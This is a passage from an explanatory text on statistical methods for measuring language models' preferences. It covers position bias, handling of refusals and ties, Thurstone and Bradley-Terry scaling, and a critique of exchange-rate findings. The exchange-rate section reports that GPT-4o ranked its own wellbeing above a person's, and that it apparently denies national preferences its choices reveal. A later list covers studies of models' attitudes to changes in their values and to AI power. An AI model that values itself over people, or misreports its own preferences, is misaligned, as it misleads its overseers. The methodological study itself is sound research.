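where the sum now includes *i* itself. To get the total chance that *i* wins, integrate over all *x*. Substituting *t* = e^(−*x*) turns the integral into that of e^(−*St*) from zero to infinity, which is 1/*S*. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/*S* by exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) gives the softmax formula. This is the multinomial logit model from the previous section, with temperature as the scale of the noise.

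When a model chooses between two labels, A and B, the log odds of it choosing A are (*u*ᴀ − *u*ʙ)/τ, where *u* is a label's logit and τ is the temperature. A logit gap of 0.3 produces a 57–43 split at a temperature of 1 and a 95–5 split at a temperature of 0.1. A low temperature can make a slight leaning look like a firm preference, so win rates from studies with different temperatures aren't comparable.

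The derivation holds for any logits, including those for the next word of a recipe, so it doesn't show that logits measure how much a model values things. It also holds for a model that answers "A" to everything, which has a high logit for "A". The utilities in the formula belong to labels in one particular prompt. Treating them as utilities of the items requires assuming that an item's utility stays the same when the item changes position, gets a new letter or is compared with a different item. Preference cycles can occur between prompts but not within one, because the logits in a single prompt are numbers and so have an order.

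Buchanan and Foster make the same point, and they tested the assumption. In one test they paired each of 170 portfolios with itself, so the two labels should have been equally likely. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, averaging about 58 to 42. Qwen 3 14B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet put nearly all the probability on one label. Models with a strong position bias can still choose sensibly. After a correction for position, all 12 models favoured the better portfolio whenever one had both a higher return and a lower risk.

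### A bias that averages to 50 per cent

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask in both orders and average. Here is how that works for four imaginary respondents who compare items X and Y:

| Respondent | X wins when listed first | X wins when listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Picks at random without reading | 50% | 50% | 50% |
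| Has read both and is indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Prefers X, but has a strong bias towards the first option | 99.9% | 0.7% | 50.3% |

Averaging the answers over both orders of the options hides the difference between a respondent that is indifferent, one that picks at random, and one that always picks the first option. Reporting each order separately reveals the one that always picks the first option. Improving one of the options distinguishes the other two, because an indifferent respondent will switch to the improved option and a random one will keep picking at random.

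The last respondent in the table is the most troublesome. Its preference for X is *d* = 1 and its bias towards the first option is *b* = 6, both in logits. Without the bias, it would choose X 73 per cent of the time, but averaging the percentages from the two orders almost erases that preference. Averaging the logits would keep it. The logit gap between the first and second option is *b* + *d* when X comes first and *b* − *d* when Y does, so half the difference between the two gaps is exactly *d*. Buchanan and Foster use this correction. It works if the bias adds the same amount in both orders and the probabilities are precise even near 0 and 1.

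Mazeika and colleagues averaged the choices over both orders. In an appendix, they argue that this does more than correct for order, because always picking "A" is how a language model expresses indifference when the question forces a choice. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but it consistently picked the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Across many models, averaging also helped the fitted utilities predict held-out answers.

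The opposing view is that position bias is a habit that overwhelms weak preferences. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) raise a general objection to counterbalancing that applies here. They compare counterbalancing to an exam in which one student always marks the first option. If the examiner swaps the options on half the papers, the student's judgment will look balanced, but the habit remains and the examiner has only "averaged it out of sight".

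Mazeika and colleagues' evidence fits both views. A model with a fixed bias toward "A" will pick "A" in both orders whenever its preference is weaker than the bias, which would produce the same pattern with the car. Averaging the two orders removes a constant bias, so it would improve predictions whether or not the bias expresses anything. Their description of GPT-4o as lacking a "strong opinion" about the $3,000 is also compatible with a weak preference, and if it has one, recording 50 per cent is still a mistake.

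For open-weight models, logits could show whether a model is indifferent or has a preference hidden by a habit of answering "A". Researchers can raise the sum from $1,000 to $10,000 in small steps and compute *d* at each step. If the model is indifferent over a range of sums, *d* should stay near zero across that range, but if a habit is hiding a preference, *d* should rise steadily even while the model keeps answering "A". For closed models, researchers can take the pairs that always produce the same letter and ask about them differently, for example by letting the model reason first or by offering "no preference" as an answer (though a later section shows that neutral options also change how well stated preferences match behaviour). An indifferent model should keep splitting its choices between the two items or choose the neutral answer, while a model with a hidden preference should start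 to pick the same item in both orders.

Won and colleagues put 18 dilemmas to nine models, 20 times in each order, and called a dilemma "locked" if the model's most common letter was the same in both orders. A model that picked letters at random would lock about six of the 18. In 20 random picks, each letter has a 41.2 per cent chance of a majority (ties account for the rest), so the chance of the same majority in both orders is 2 × 0.412², or 34 per cent. GPT-5.5 had no locked dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.8 had 11 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had all 18.

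They then asked again under other conditions. Opus, which had first answered through Anthropic's command-line client, had 7 locked dilemmas through the company's API and 4 with reasoning enabled. Its decisiveness, on a scale from 0 (every dilemma at 50–50) to 1 (no variation), was 0.34 at first, 0.66 through the API and 0.64 with reasoning enabled. When DeepSeek's reasoning was enabled, its locked dilemmas fell from 18 to 4, while its decisiveness rose from 0.06 to 0.63.

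For these dilemmas, the hidden-preference view seems more plausible, because a change of software shouldn't turn real indifference into firm choices. But reasoning may create a preference, and Won and colleagues avoid calling the later answers the models' true values. Most of the rise for Opus came from the change of client, with reasoning off both times. Researchers should therefore report how they accessed the model as well as which model they used.

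### How large the errors are

Position bias varies widely between models and tasks. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed experiments in which language models chose between texts by people and texts by other models. Across 27 runs, the share of answers favouring the first text ranged from 11 per cent (GPT-3.5 on film summaries) to 92 per cent (Llama 3.1 70B on product descriptions). Where the data allowed the check, the order of the texts determined the choice on about 41 per cent of items. Two runs of GPT-3.5 on the same comparison on the same day gave first-choice rates of 11 and 49 per cent, so a researcher can't safely reuse a correction from an earlier run.

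Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, estimated error rates without correct answers to check against, which studies of values also lack. He had six models compare 100 texts of each of five kinds. When GPT-4.1 mini compared short poems, swapping the order of the two poems changed its choice on 39 per cent of pairs. Two more complete runs gave the same figure to within a tenth of a percentage point, so repetition alone would have made these answers look very reliable.

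Li then estimated that random errors at a rate of 13 per cent would disturb the overall ranking as much as the real answers did. With a separate rate for each order, the estimates were 15.5 per cent when the better poem came first and 10 per cent when it came second. These figures are probably too low for close pairs. If errors struck every pair independently at a rate of 13 per cent, swapping the two poems should produce a contradiction in only 23 per cent of pairs (2 × 0.13 × 0.87). The observed rate was higher, most likely because contradictions cluster among poems of similar quality, where they hardly affect the ranking. The estimates also depend on the prompt. Leaving out the type of text, translating the prompt into Chinese or dropping the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the question) each changed them by more than a third on average.

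### Refusals, ties and "it depends"

Some replies don't choose either item. In Won and colleagues' study, Opus refused 10.3 per cent of the time through the programming interface, objecting that a one-letter answer would distort a judgment that depended on the situation, or that the decision wasn't its to make. It never refused through the command-line client, so a study that used only the client would have recorded 720 choices with no sign of an objection. In a separate test, adding a system prompt of the kind used for AI agents reduced its refusals from 85 in 720 replies to none.

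Careless parsing can also hide refusals. Won and colleagues' first program counted any "A" or "B" in a reply as the answer. On one dilemma, 26 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 40 replies were refusals or hedges such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B", but the program extracted a letter from them, which made the dilemma look locked. The researchers could correct this because they had saved the full replies.

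The simplest way to handle replies that don't choose either option is to discard them, as Chawla and colleagues did with unreadable replies. Suppose a model answers the same question 40 times, choosing X nine times, Y once and neither 30 times, when it answers "it depends". If those 30 replies are discarded, X wins 90 per cent of the time, and the logit utility gap is ln 9, or 2.2. If each counts as half a win for each side, X has 24 wins out of 40, or 60 per cent, and the gap is 0.4. Discarding the replies makes the gap more than five times as large, even though the model did not choose in three-quarters of its answers.

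The Davidson model gives ties a probability of their own. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, set it out with π = exp(*u*) as the strength of each item:

P(X wins) = π_X / (π_X + π_Y + ν√(π_Xπ_Y)),

P(tie) = ν√(π_Xπ_Y) / (π_X + π_Y + ν√(π_Xπ_Y)).

The parameter ν controls how common ties are, and for a given ν they are most likely between items of equal strength. Fitting the invented pair alone would give a ν of 10 and strengths of 9 to 1, the same ratio as after discarding the ties. But researchers normally fit one ν to all the pairs. If the other pairs put ν at 1, the 30 ties would bring the strengths closer together, to about 1.8 to 1. The estimated strengths for one pair therefore depend on how often the language model ties on the others. Ameli and colleagues found a single ν inadequate for people's votes on chatbots, because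 its errors on ties exceeded 10 per cent. They let ν vary between pairs instead.

A tie is also different from a refusal. A language model may refuse to choose which of two people a car should hit because it objects to the question, even if it would strongly favour one answer when forced. If that refusal is recorded as a tie, the Davidson model would treat it as evidence that the two options are close.

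Chawla and colleagues add a random-choice term instead:

P(X wins) = α/2 + (1 − α) × σ(*u*_X − *u*_Y),

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) is the usual logit probability. With probability α the model flips a fair coin, and otherwise it follows its utilities. They introduced the term because models that resist a hard choice sometimes say that they are picking at random. It suits replies that contain an arbitrary letter, but it can't recover refusals that the program has already thrown away. Each fitted ordering also has only one α for all pairs, although models presumably pick at random more often on some questions than on others.

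None of these treatments is right for every kind of non-answer, so it helps to check how much the result depends on the treatment. In the example, X's share is 22.5 per cent if every "it depends" counts as a choice of Y, and 97.5 per cent if every one counts as a choice of X. With a range that wide, the answers don't establish which item the model prefers.

Adding a "can't say" option makes refusals easier to count but introduces position bias. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated three answer options through every position in a test of social bias. The overall abstention rate hardly changed, but 7.8 per cent of items switched between an answer and an abstention depending only on the order of the options.

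### A protocol to follow or check

1. Record the exact model, the client, the system prompt, the temperature and whether reasoning is on. Use a temperature of 1 if the model allows it.
2. Write at least two wordings that ask the same question and assign no role.
3. Show each pair in both orders and with both assignments of labels, in a new conversation each time. If there is a neutral option, rotate it through every position.
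4. Read the label probabilities if they are available and the model answers without reasoning. Otherwise, take at least 20 samples in each order.
5. Save every reply in full. Count a choice only if the whole answer is a permitted label, and keep separate counts of refusals, ties and unreadable replies.
6. Include pairs of identical items, which reveal bias, as well as control items with known answers.
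7. Report the share of pairs with the same favoured position in both orders, and compare it with the share expected by chance. Do the same for labels.
8. Fit the scale once without the non-answers and once with them as half-wins. Don't rely on any difference between items that appears in only one of the two.

For 30 items, with two wordings and ten samples of each version, this comes to 34,800 replies. If that is too many, taking fewer samples is better than dropping an order or a labelling, because more samples reduce only random error.

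## Fitting one scale with the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models

A comparison study produces a table of win counts. Fitting a choice model reduces this table to one number per item, the item's scale value. The model gives the probability that one item beats another as a function of their scale values. The standard choice models, Thurstone and Bradley-Terry, are both random utility models and differ only in their noise distribution.

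### Normal noise

Thurstone assumed that the same item makes a slightly different impression each time. On any one occasion, the utility of A is its average μ_A plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ_A, and A wins if its utility is higher than B's. The difference between the two utilities is then also normal, which gives

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)).

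Here Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and ρ is the correlation between the two errors.

Inverting the formula converts percentages into distances. In the first section's example, 90 per cent of students called A worse than B, and 55 per cent called B worse than C. These rates correspond to 1.28 and 0.13 standard deviations, so the gap between A and B is about ten times the gap between B and C if both differences are equally noisy.

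The full formula has more unknowns than the data can settle, because there are as many correlations as there are win rates. Thurstone therefore listed five cases. Case I is the full formula for one respondent who judges repeatedly, and Case II applies it to a group whose members each judge once. Case III sets the correlations to zero. Case IV also assumes that the standard deviations are nearly equal, and Case V makes them exactly equal. If the unit of the scale is the standard deviation of a difference, Case V reduces to

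P(A beats B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B).

Mazeika and colleagues use Thurstone's Case III, which assumes independent errors and gives each outcome its own variance. The separate variances are useful when an item is vague and the language model judges it differently from one occasion to the next. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92 per cent of comparisons. If A's standard deviation is 2 and B's stays at 0.5, A wins only 69 per cent.

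Assuming independent errors is harder to defend when two items have a lot in common. For example, if "ten people recover" and "eleven people recover" have utilities 0.05 apart and standard deviations of 0.5, independent errors imply that a respondent will choose eleven over ten 53 per cent of the time. But anything that makes ten recoveries seem more or less valuable should affect eleven in the same way. If the errors have a correlation of 0.999, the prediction rises to 99 per cent, which is closer to what a sensible respondent would do.

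### Gumbel noise

The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal errors with Gumbel errors, which the previous section used to derive softmax. For two items, softmax becomes the logistic curve

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*_A − *u*_B))) = π_A / (π_A + π_B),

where π = exp(*u*) is the item's strength.

One can also think of the choice as a race. If an item's utility *U* has Gumbel noise, then *T* = exp(−*U*) behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at a constant rate π. The item with the highest utility has the shortest wait, so it wins the race.

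Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without assuming any noise. His choice axiom implies that the odds of choosing A over B are the same whatever other options are available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives and is tested in a later section. If it holds, each item has a fixed strength, and the probability of choosing it from any set is its strength divided by the set's total strength.

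The Plackett-Luce model extends this to rankings. The respondent picks a favourite, then picks the best of what remains, and so on. In terms of the race, the ranking is the order in which the items finish. For three items,

P(A, then B, then C) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + π_C) × π_B / (π_B + π_C).

If A, B and C have strengths of 9, 3 and 1, the probability of ranking them in that order is 9/13 × 3/4, or 52 per cent. The model implies that C comes last 73 per cent of the time if the respondent picks the best item first, but 69 per cent if the respondent picks the worst item first, with strengths of 1/9, 1/3 and 1. A researcher who turns best-worst answers into rankings is therefore also choosing between slightly different models.

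### Finding the numbers

Let *w*_AB be the number of times A beat B. The usual method, maximum likelihood, looks for the utilities that make the observed answers most probable, which means maximising

Σ [*w*_AB ln P(A beats B) + *w*_BA ln P(B beats A)],

summed over all pairs. In the Bradley-Terry model, the slope of this sum with respect to *u*_A is the number of wins A actually had minus the number the model predicts. At the maximum the slope is zero, so the fitted model predicts exactly the right total for every item, even if it gets the individual pairs wrong.

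Only differences between utilities enter the formulas. Adding 10 to every utility changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a utility of 2 isn't twice a utility of 1. Researchers often set the average to zero. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) instead sets the utility of "no change" to zero, so the sign of a utility shows whether an outcome is preferred to no change. The unit is also a convention, since it depends on the size of the noise, and so partly on the temperature.

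An item that wins every comparison has no best-fitting utility. Raising its utility always brings the predicted win rate closer to 100 per cent, so the likelihood keeps rising and the estimate grows without limit. The same happens when one group of items wins every comparison with the rest.

Undefeated items are common in studies of language models, whose answers can be very consistent. One remedy is to add half a win to each side, so that 20 wins out of 20 become 20.5 to 0.5 and the Bradley-Terry gap is ln 41, or 3.7. Adding a tenth of a win instead gives a gap of 5.3, and adding half a win when the item has won 40 out of 40 gives 4.4. A penalty that pulls all the utilities towards their average has a similar effect. With either method, the answers put the item at the top, but its distance from the others depends mostly on the researcher's choices.

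### Two rates of 75 per cent, and then 60

Suppose A beats B 75 per cent of the time, and B beats C 75 per cent of the time. How often should A beat C?

If A beats B 75 per cent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. If B beats C at the same rate, the Bradley-Terry model multiplies the odds, so A should beat C at 9 to 1, or 90 per cent of the time. Thurstone's model with equal variances adds distances. A 75 per cent win rate corresponds to a distance of 0.674, so A and C are 1.349 apart, and A should win Φ(1.349), or 91 per cent, of the time. The models rarely differ by more than this, except at the extremes. Over four such steps, Bradley-Terry gives the weakest item a 1.2 per cent chance of beating the strongest, and Thurstone gives it 0.35 per cent.

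Now suppose that A in fact beats C only 60 per cent of the time. With 20 answers per pair, this may be chance. The gap between 60 and 90 per cent is only about two standard errors, allowing for the uncertainty in all three rates, and a study with thousands of triples will contain many gaps this large. With 80 answers per pair, the gap would be about four standard errors, and chance would be a poor explanation.

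Unequal variances and correlated errors can't explain it either. The error in the difference between A and C is the sum of the errors in the A-B and B-C differences, so its standard deviation is at most the sum of their standard deviations. A leads B by 0.674 times the standard deviation for that pair, and B leads C by 0.674 times the standard deviation for theirs. A therefore leads C by at least 0.674 times the standard deviation for A and C, which means A wins at least 75 per cent of the time.

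So if the 60 per cent is real, one of the normal model's assumptions is wrong. The utilities may change from pair to pair, for example because A and C share a feature that draws attention to a different consideration. A strong position bias on that one pair could also pull its average towards 50 per cent, or the respondent may switch between several orderings, which the next section covers.

These answers contain no cycle, since A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. An ordinary fit check could easily miss the problem. Suppose A beats B in 15 of 20 comparisons, B beats C in 15 of 20, and A beats C in 12 of 20. The fitted Bradley-Terry model predicts rates of 62, 62 and 73 per cent. Each is about 13 percentage points off, but the model predicts the right winner for all three pairs, so its accuracy by the most common measure is 100 per cent.

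### The fit in "Utility Engineering"

That measure is the main one in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstone model to each of their 23 language models, 18 open and five proprietary. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs. They asked about 8,965 of these, or 7 per cent, and collected 20 answers for each. They began with a random set of pairs in which each outcome appeared twice. After each fit, they randomly chose up to 500 new pairs that were in both the closest 10 per cent in utility and the least-compared 20 per cent.

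Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on a random sample of pairs that the fit hadn't used, so the adaptive selection didn't bias the test. GPT-4o's utilities predicted the option it usually preferred in 92.0 per cent of these pairs, compared with 50.3 per cent when the same statistical model was fitted to random answers. Across language models, accuracy rose with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with a correlation of 0.76. Some of that rise may come from better reading comprehension.

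Cycles were also rare. GPT-4o's reported figure is −1.61 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 2.5 per cent, so it doesn't seem to be one of the models in which cycles fell below 1 per cent. Coin flips would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples, so GPT-4o's answers were far from random.

These results show that a single ordering predicts most of GPT-4o's choices. They are weaker evidence about the distances between options, because the accuracy measure counts only which option wins. Randomly drawn pairs also tend to be easy, such as a kayak against an asteroid impact, and a single scale is most likely to mispredict close pairs.

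The evidence that distances between utilities are meaningful comes from lotteries. If they are meaningful, an even chance of $100 or nothing should have a utility halfway between the utilities of $100 and nothing. Mazeika and colleagues found that the average departure from this rule fell as models' MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. The pattern also appeared when the lotteries had unstated probabilities, such as those that depended on the result of a future election. This is better evidence for meaningful distances than held-out accuracy is, but it shows only that the rule fits capable models better than weak ones, not that it fits them exactly.

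They ran a similar test on means and ends. In 20 small scenarios, a first step such as working hard made a good or bad result more likely. Larger models tended to value the first step according to how much they valued its likely results. When the realistic probabilities were replaced with absurd ones, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the value of the step matched the value of its results much less closely.

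Next they looked for the utilities inside the network. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts some quantity from a network's internal activity. They trained probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the activity when the language model read that outcome alone. For Llama 3.2 1B, the probe predicted preferences with an accuracy close to chance. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was nearly as accurate as the directly fitted utilities, so the larger model's activity contains this information before it compares any outcomes. A probe can't show whether the network uses the information to choose, and general pleasantness might be enough to predict many of the choices.

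The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum a language model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. This agreement supports the fitted utilities because it appeared without a forced choice between "A" and "B". But the paper describes the result as utility maximisation, which is a stronger claim than the test supports, because the models were still answering hypothetical questions.

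Other experiments applied the scale to particular subjects:

- **Time.** The language models chose between $1,000 now and other sums up to 60 months later. In larger models, the value of delayed money followed a hyperbolic curve, as it does in people, more closely than an exponential one.
- **Power.** The more capable a model was, the less it tended to favour outcomes that gave an AI coercive power (a correlation of −0.64). Its liking for other kinds of power was moderate and showed no clear trend.
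- **Changes to its values.** Some outcomes described a future in which the model's preference between two items had reversed. More capable models rated these reversals lower when the original preference was strong. That is an attitude to a described future, and Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models resist changes.
- **Retraining.** The researchers simulated a citizens' assembly with Llama 3.3 70B, using profiles from US census data, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on its votes. Agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

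### Exchange rates between lives

The paper's best-known results are its exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues wrote outcomes that each consisted of *N* units of some good X, such as lives saved in a given country. They fitted a utility to each outcome and then drew a curve through the utilities for each good:

*U*_X(*N*) = *a*_X ln *N* + *b*_X.

The slope *a* measures how much the language model responds to numbers, and the intercept *b* is the utility of a single unit. The logarithm means that going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. To find how many units of X are worth as much as a given number of units of Y, one sets the two curves equal. If both have the same slope, the answer is

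*N*_X / *N*_Y = exp((*b*_Y − *b*_X) / *a*).

By this method, GPT-4o appeared to value one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. Lives in China ranked above American ones, and lives in Pakistan ranked above both. In a similar experiment on wellbeing, measured in years of healthy life, GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. According to the paper, the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

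The formula divides a difference in utility by the slope and then takes an exponential, which makes the ratio very sensitive to small errors. Suppose the utility gap between two groups is 0.2. If both outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, this is a weak preference, about 56 to 44 when the numbers of lives are equal. The exchange rate depends on *a*:

| Slope *a* | How often 1,000 lives beat 1 life in the same group | Exchange rate for a gap of 0.2 |
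|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | exp(0.4) = 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 69% | exp(2) = 7.4 |

The respondent in the second row prefers one group over the other no more strongly than the respondent in the first. Its choices depend less on the number of lives, so it takes many more lives to offset a slight preference. A headline of "seven lives for one" would misrepresent what is unusual about this respondent, so any published exchange rate should come with its slope.

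Mazeika and colleagues dropped any good whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05. A curve just inside that limit has a root-mean-square error of about 0.22, slightly more than the gap in the table. The error in the curve as a whole should be smaller, because it averages over several quantities. Still, with a slope near 0.1, the rate would have a wide margin of error.

When the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on the quantity. For example, if goods X and Y have equal intercepts and slopes of 0.4 and 0.5 (invented numbers), one unit of X is worth one unit of Y, but matching 1,000 units of Y takes about 5,600 units of X. It would be safer to put the curves directly into the choice model, estimate *a* and *b* from the answers in one step, and report a margin of error for the rate at a stated quantity.

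### Objections and newer models

Critics of the exchange rates object most to the words "willing to trade". GPT-4o answered many separate questions about which state of the world it preferred, and the researchers calculated the trade from a curve. It never gave up one person's life for another's, even in a story. It may have read the questions as asking which piece of news was better. It also had to answer with a single letter, so the rates are weak evidence of what it would conclude after thinking the matter through.

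Mazeika and colleagues concede part of this when discussing their paper's limitations. Each outcome is news relative to a starting point that the prompt doesn't specify, so a language model that assumed cancer was already cured would put a low value on hearing of a cure. They report little distortion from this in practice, though they think it needs more study.

Their main defence is that the utilities barely change with the presentation. They translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, changed the option labels and placed the questions after long software-engineering tasks. The utilities correlated highly throughout. As with the rewordings described earlier, individual ratios could still change a lot. If the true utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each version of the test adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, two versions still correlate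 at 0.96. But errors of that size can change an exchange rate severalfold when the slope is low.

Hypothetical preferences are arguably also worth studying for their own sake. If a person consistently ranked one nationality's lives below another's, most people would find that worrying even if the person had never acted on it. That seems like a good reason to care about the ranking, but it doesn't make the ten-to-one figure any more precise.

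Later studies have repeated parts of the work on newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted Thurstone scales to seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They used four separate lists, covering people of different religions, animals, people of different countries, and US policies. Average accuracy on held-out pairs was 94.4 per cent, and the lowest of the 28 fits reached 88.9. The main finding about coherence therefore holds up well. (The same models didn't write better essays when a favoured outcome was the prize, which a later section discusses.)

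The preference between countries also partly reappeared. DeepSeek's three highest-ranked outcomes on the country list were saving 60 people from Kenya, 60 from Ethiopia and 60 from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GPT-5.4 mini's were saving 60 people from Indonesia, 60 from Bangladesh and 60 from Vietnam. Saving one person from Russia or Saudi Arabia ranked near the bottom for both models.

Zhou and Ackerman didn't calculate exchange rates, but their published utilities allow a rough estimate for one pair. DeepSeek's utility for saving Christians rises from −2.57 for one person to 2.49 for 1,000, which implies a slope of about 0.73. Its utility for saving one Christian is 0.04 higher than for saving one atheist, so the exchange rate is about 1.06. For 1,000 people, the gap is at most 0.28 and the rate at most 1.5. GPT-4o's exchange rate was about ten to one in favour of atheists. The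 DeepSeek estimate covers a single pair in a different language model, and Zhou and Ackerman used a temperature of zero, which leaves little graded information about distances. But it shows that a ratio like GPT-4o's isn't a general feature of these models.

*LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a blog post by Arctotherium, reports less reassuring results on race and sex. Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models and found only one that treated the groups roughly equally. Because the method is similar, the same doubts about the size of the ratios apply.

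Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the numbers stay the same when the task changes. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare every pair of 50 outcomes. The models answered the question either on its own or as part of writing something, such as a news article or a Reddit post, and could reason before choosing. The order of the outcomes stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but the exchange rates changed. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude it was 3.68 times the lowest.

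Those rates are a different quantity from the earlier ones. Trhlik and colleagues divided one outcome's utility by the other's, with "no change" at zero. This ratio gives the number of lives that would balance only if utility rises in proportion to the number of lives, and under the logarithmic curve it doesn't. The ratio also becomes very large when the lower utility is close to zero, which may be why one pair in ten varied by a factor of about 22 or more. The median is more trustworthy, and it suggests that exchange rates should be reported with their context as well as a slope.

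### What the ordering consists of

A good fit means that one ordering predicts most of a language model's choices. This is a substantial finding for 500 very different outcomes, and random answers would not produce it. However, the fit does not show what the ordering consists of.

Each item in Zhou and Ackerman's religion list included the number of people saved, and within each religion the utilities followed that number almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.9994. The seven models' average accuracy on this list was 98.6 per cent, higher than on any other. Most of that accuracy probably comes from the models preferring 1,000 survivors to one, so it is very little evidence of how they value different religions.

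The policy list had no such built-in attribute, and accuracy was still 92.1 per cent. DeepSeek and Kimi both ranked a two-trillion-dollar Green New Deal first and a national ban on abortion last. The models could be ranking policies by expected harm, by how closely each one matches a political party, or by how favourably their training text describes it. Any of these criteria would put the Green New Deal first and the abortion ban last, so one number per policy isn't enough to determine which the models use.

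Mazeika and colleagues came closest to separating such considerations in their study of politics. They estimated the utilities of 150 US policy proposals for a group of language models and for more than 30 politicians and other political figures, using Llama 3.3 70B to simulate the political figures' answers. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these respondents differed most. The first ran from the political left to the political right and accounted for 74.0 per cent of the variance, and the second accounted for 8.8 per cent. Most of the language models were close together.

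This method finds the considerations on which respondents differ, which may not be the ones that most influence any single respondent. If every respondent gave great weight to saving lives, that consideration would hardly appear, because it would create no differences between them. The left–right axis also depends heavily on the simulated politicians, so it partly reflects how Llama represents American politics. To learn which considerations shape one language model's ordering, a researcher has to look at differences between items within that model. The pairs for which the fitted scale mispredicts the model's choice are a good place to start, because a consideration that matters only in some comparisons will show up there first.

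## Testing for cycles and reversals

If a respondent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no single scale can reproduce its answers. Such a respondent might also pay a small fee for each swap, from C to B, B to A and A back to C, and end up with the item it started with and less money. Economists call this a money pump, and *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work showing that cycles leave language models open to it. In measuring values, cycles are mainly useful as evidence of where a single scale fails, and their size helps to show why.

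### Three grades of transitivity

Because a language model's answers vary, the definition of transitivity has to use rates. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that A then beats C at least half the time. The moderate version requires that A beats C at least as often as the smaller of the two rates, and the strong version requires at least the larger. If the two rates are 80 and 65 per cent, A has to beat C at least 50 per cent of the time under the weak version, 65 under the moderate and 80 under the strong.

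Only a failure of the weak condition counts as a cycle. The previous section's example, with rates of 75, 75 and 60 per cent, passes the weak condition but fails the other two, so it is not a cycle.

A single scale with the same noise for every item implies the strong condition. As *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains, A and C are at least as far apart on such a scale as A and B or B and C, so A should beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. If the noise is normal but differs between items, or if the errors are correlated, only the moderate condition has to hold, as the previous section proved using standard deviations.

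### Telling a cycle from noise

Taking the majority answer for each pair will produce false cycles. Suppose a respondent has a true ordering but weak preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and A over C 55 per cent of the time each. With 20 answers per pair, about 12 per cent of such triples will show a cycle by chance. If the true rates are 75 per cent, about 0.4 per cent will. The raw cycle rate therefore depends on how many close pairs the list contains. A better baseline than the 25 per cent expected from coin flips is the cycle rate in answers simulated from a transitive choice model fitted to the same data, because the coin-flip rate doesn't correct for close pairs.

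Most formal tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it. If they find none, the study may have been too small. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) presents a test that instead requires evidence for transitivity. It assumes that a cycle exists and measures how much the data would have to change to fit one.

For a single triple the arithmetic is short. Take the same example with 20 answers per pair, so that A beats B 15 times, B beats C 15 times and A beats C 12 times. The easiest way to turn this into a cycle is to suppose that the true rate for A against C is 50 per cent or lower. The cost of moving an observed rate *p* to 50 per cent, with *n* answers, is

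2*n* [*p* ln(2*p*) + (1 − *p*) ln(2(1 − *p*))].

Here it is 0.8, and Toyoda's threshold for 5 per cent significance is 4.23. So these answers don't establish that the triple is transitive. A would have had to beat C in 15 of the 20 comparisons, or keep winning at 60 per cent for a little over 100. (The threshold assumes large samples, so it is only approximate at 20.)

For a longer list, the test uses the triple with the weakest evidence for transitivity, and Toyoda proves that the error rate doesn't grow with the number of items. But the test can't confirm transitivity for the whole list if any three items have similar values. It also requires the same number of answers for every pair, which rules out most adaptive designs, and it covers only the weak condition.

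### Where cycles come from

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for cycles with five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00, and each later gamble had a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize, ending with an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Tversky drew the chances as slices of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbours but the better chance when comparing the first and last gambles, which would create a cycle.

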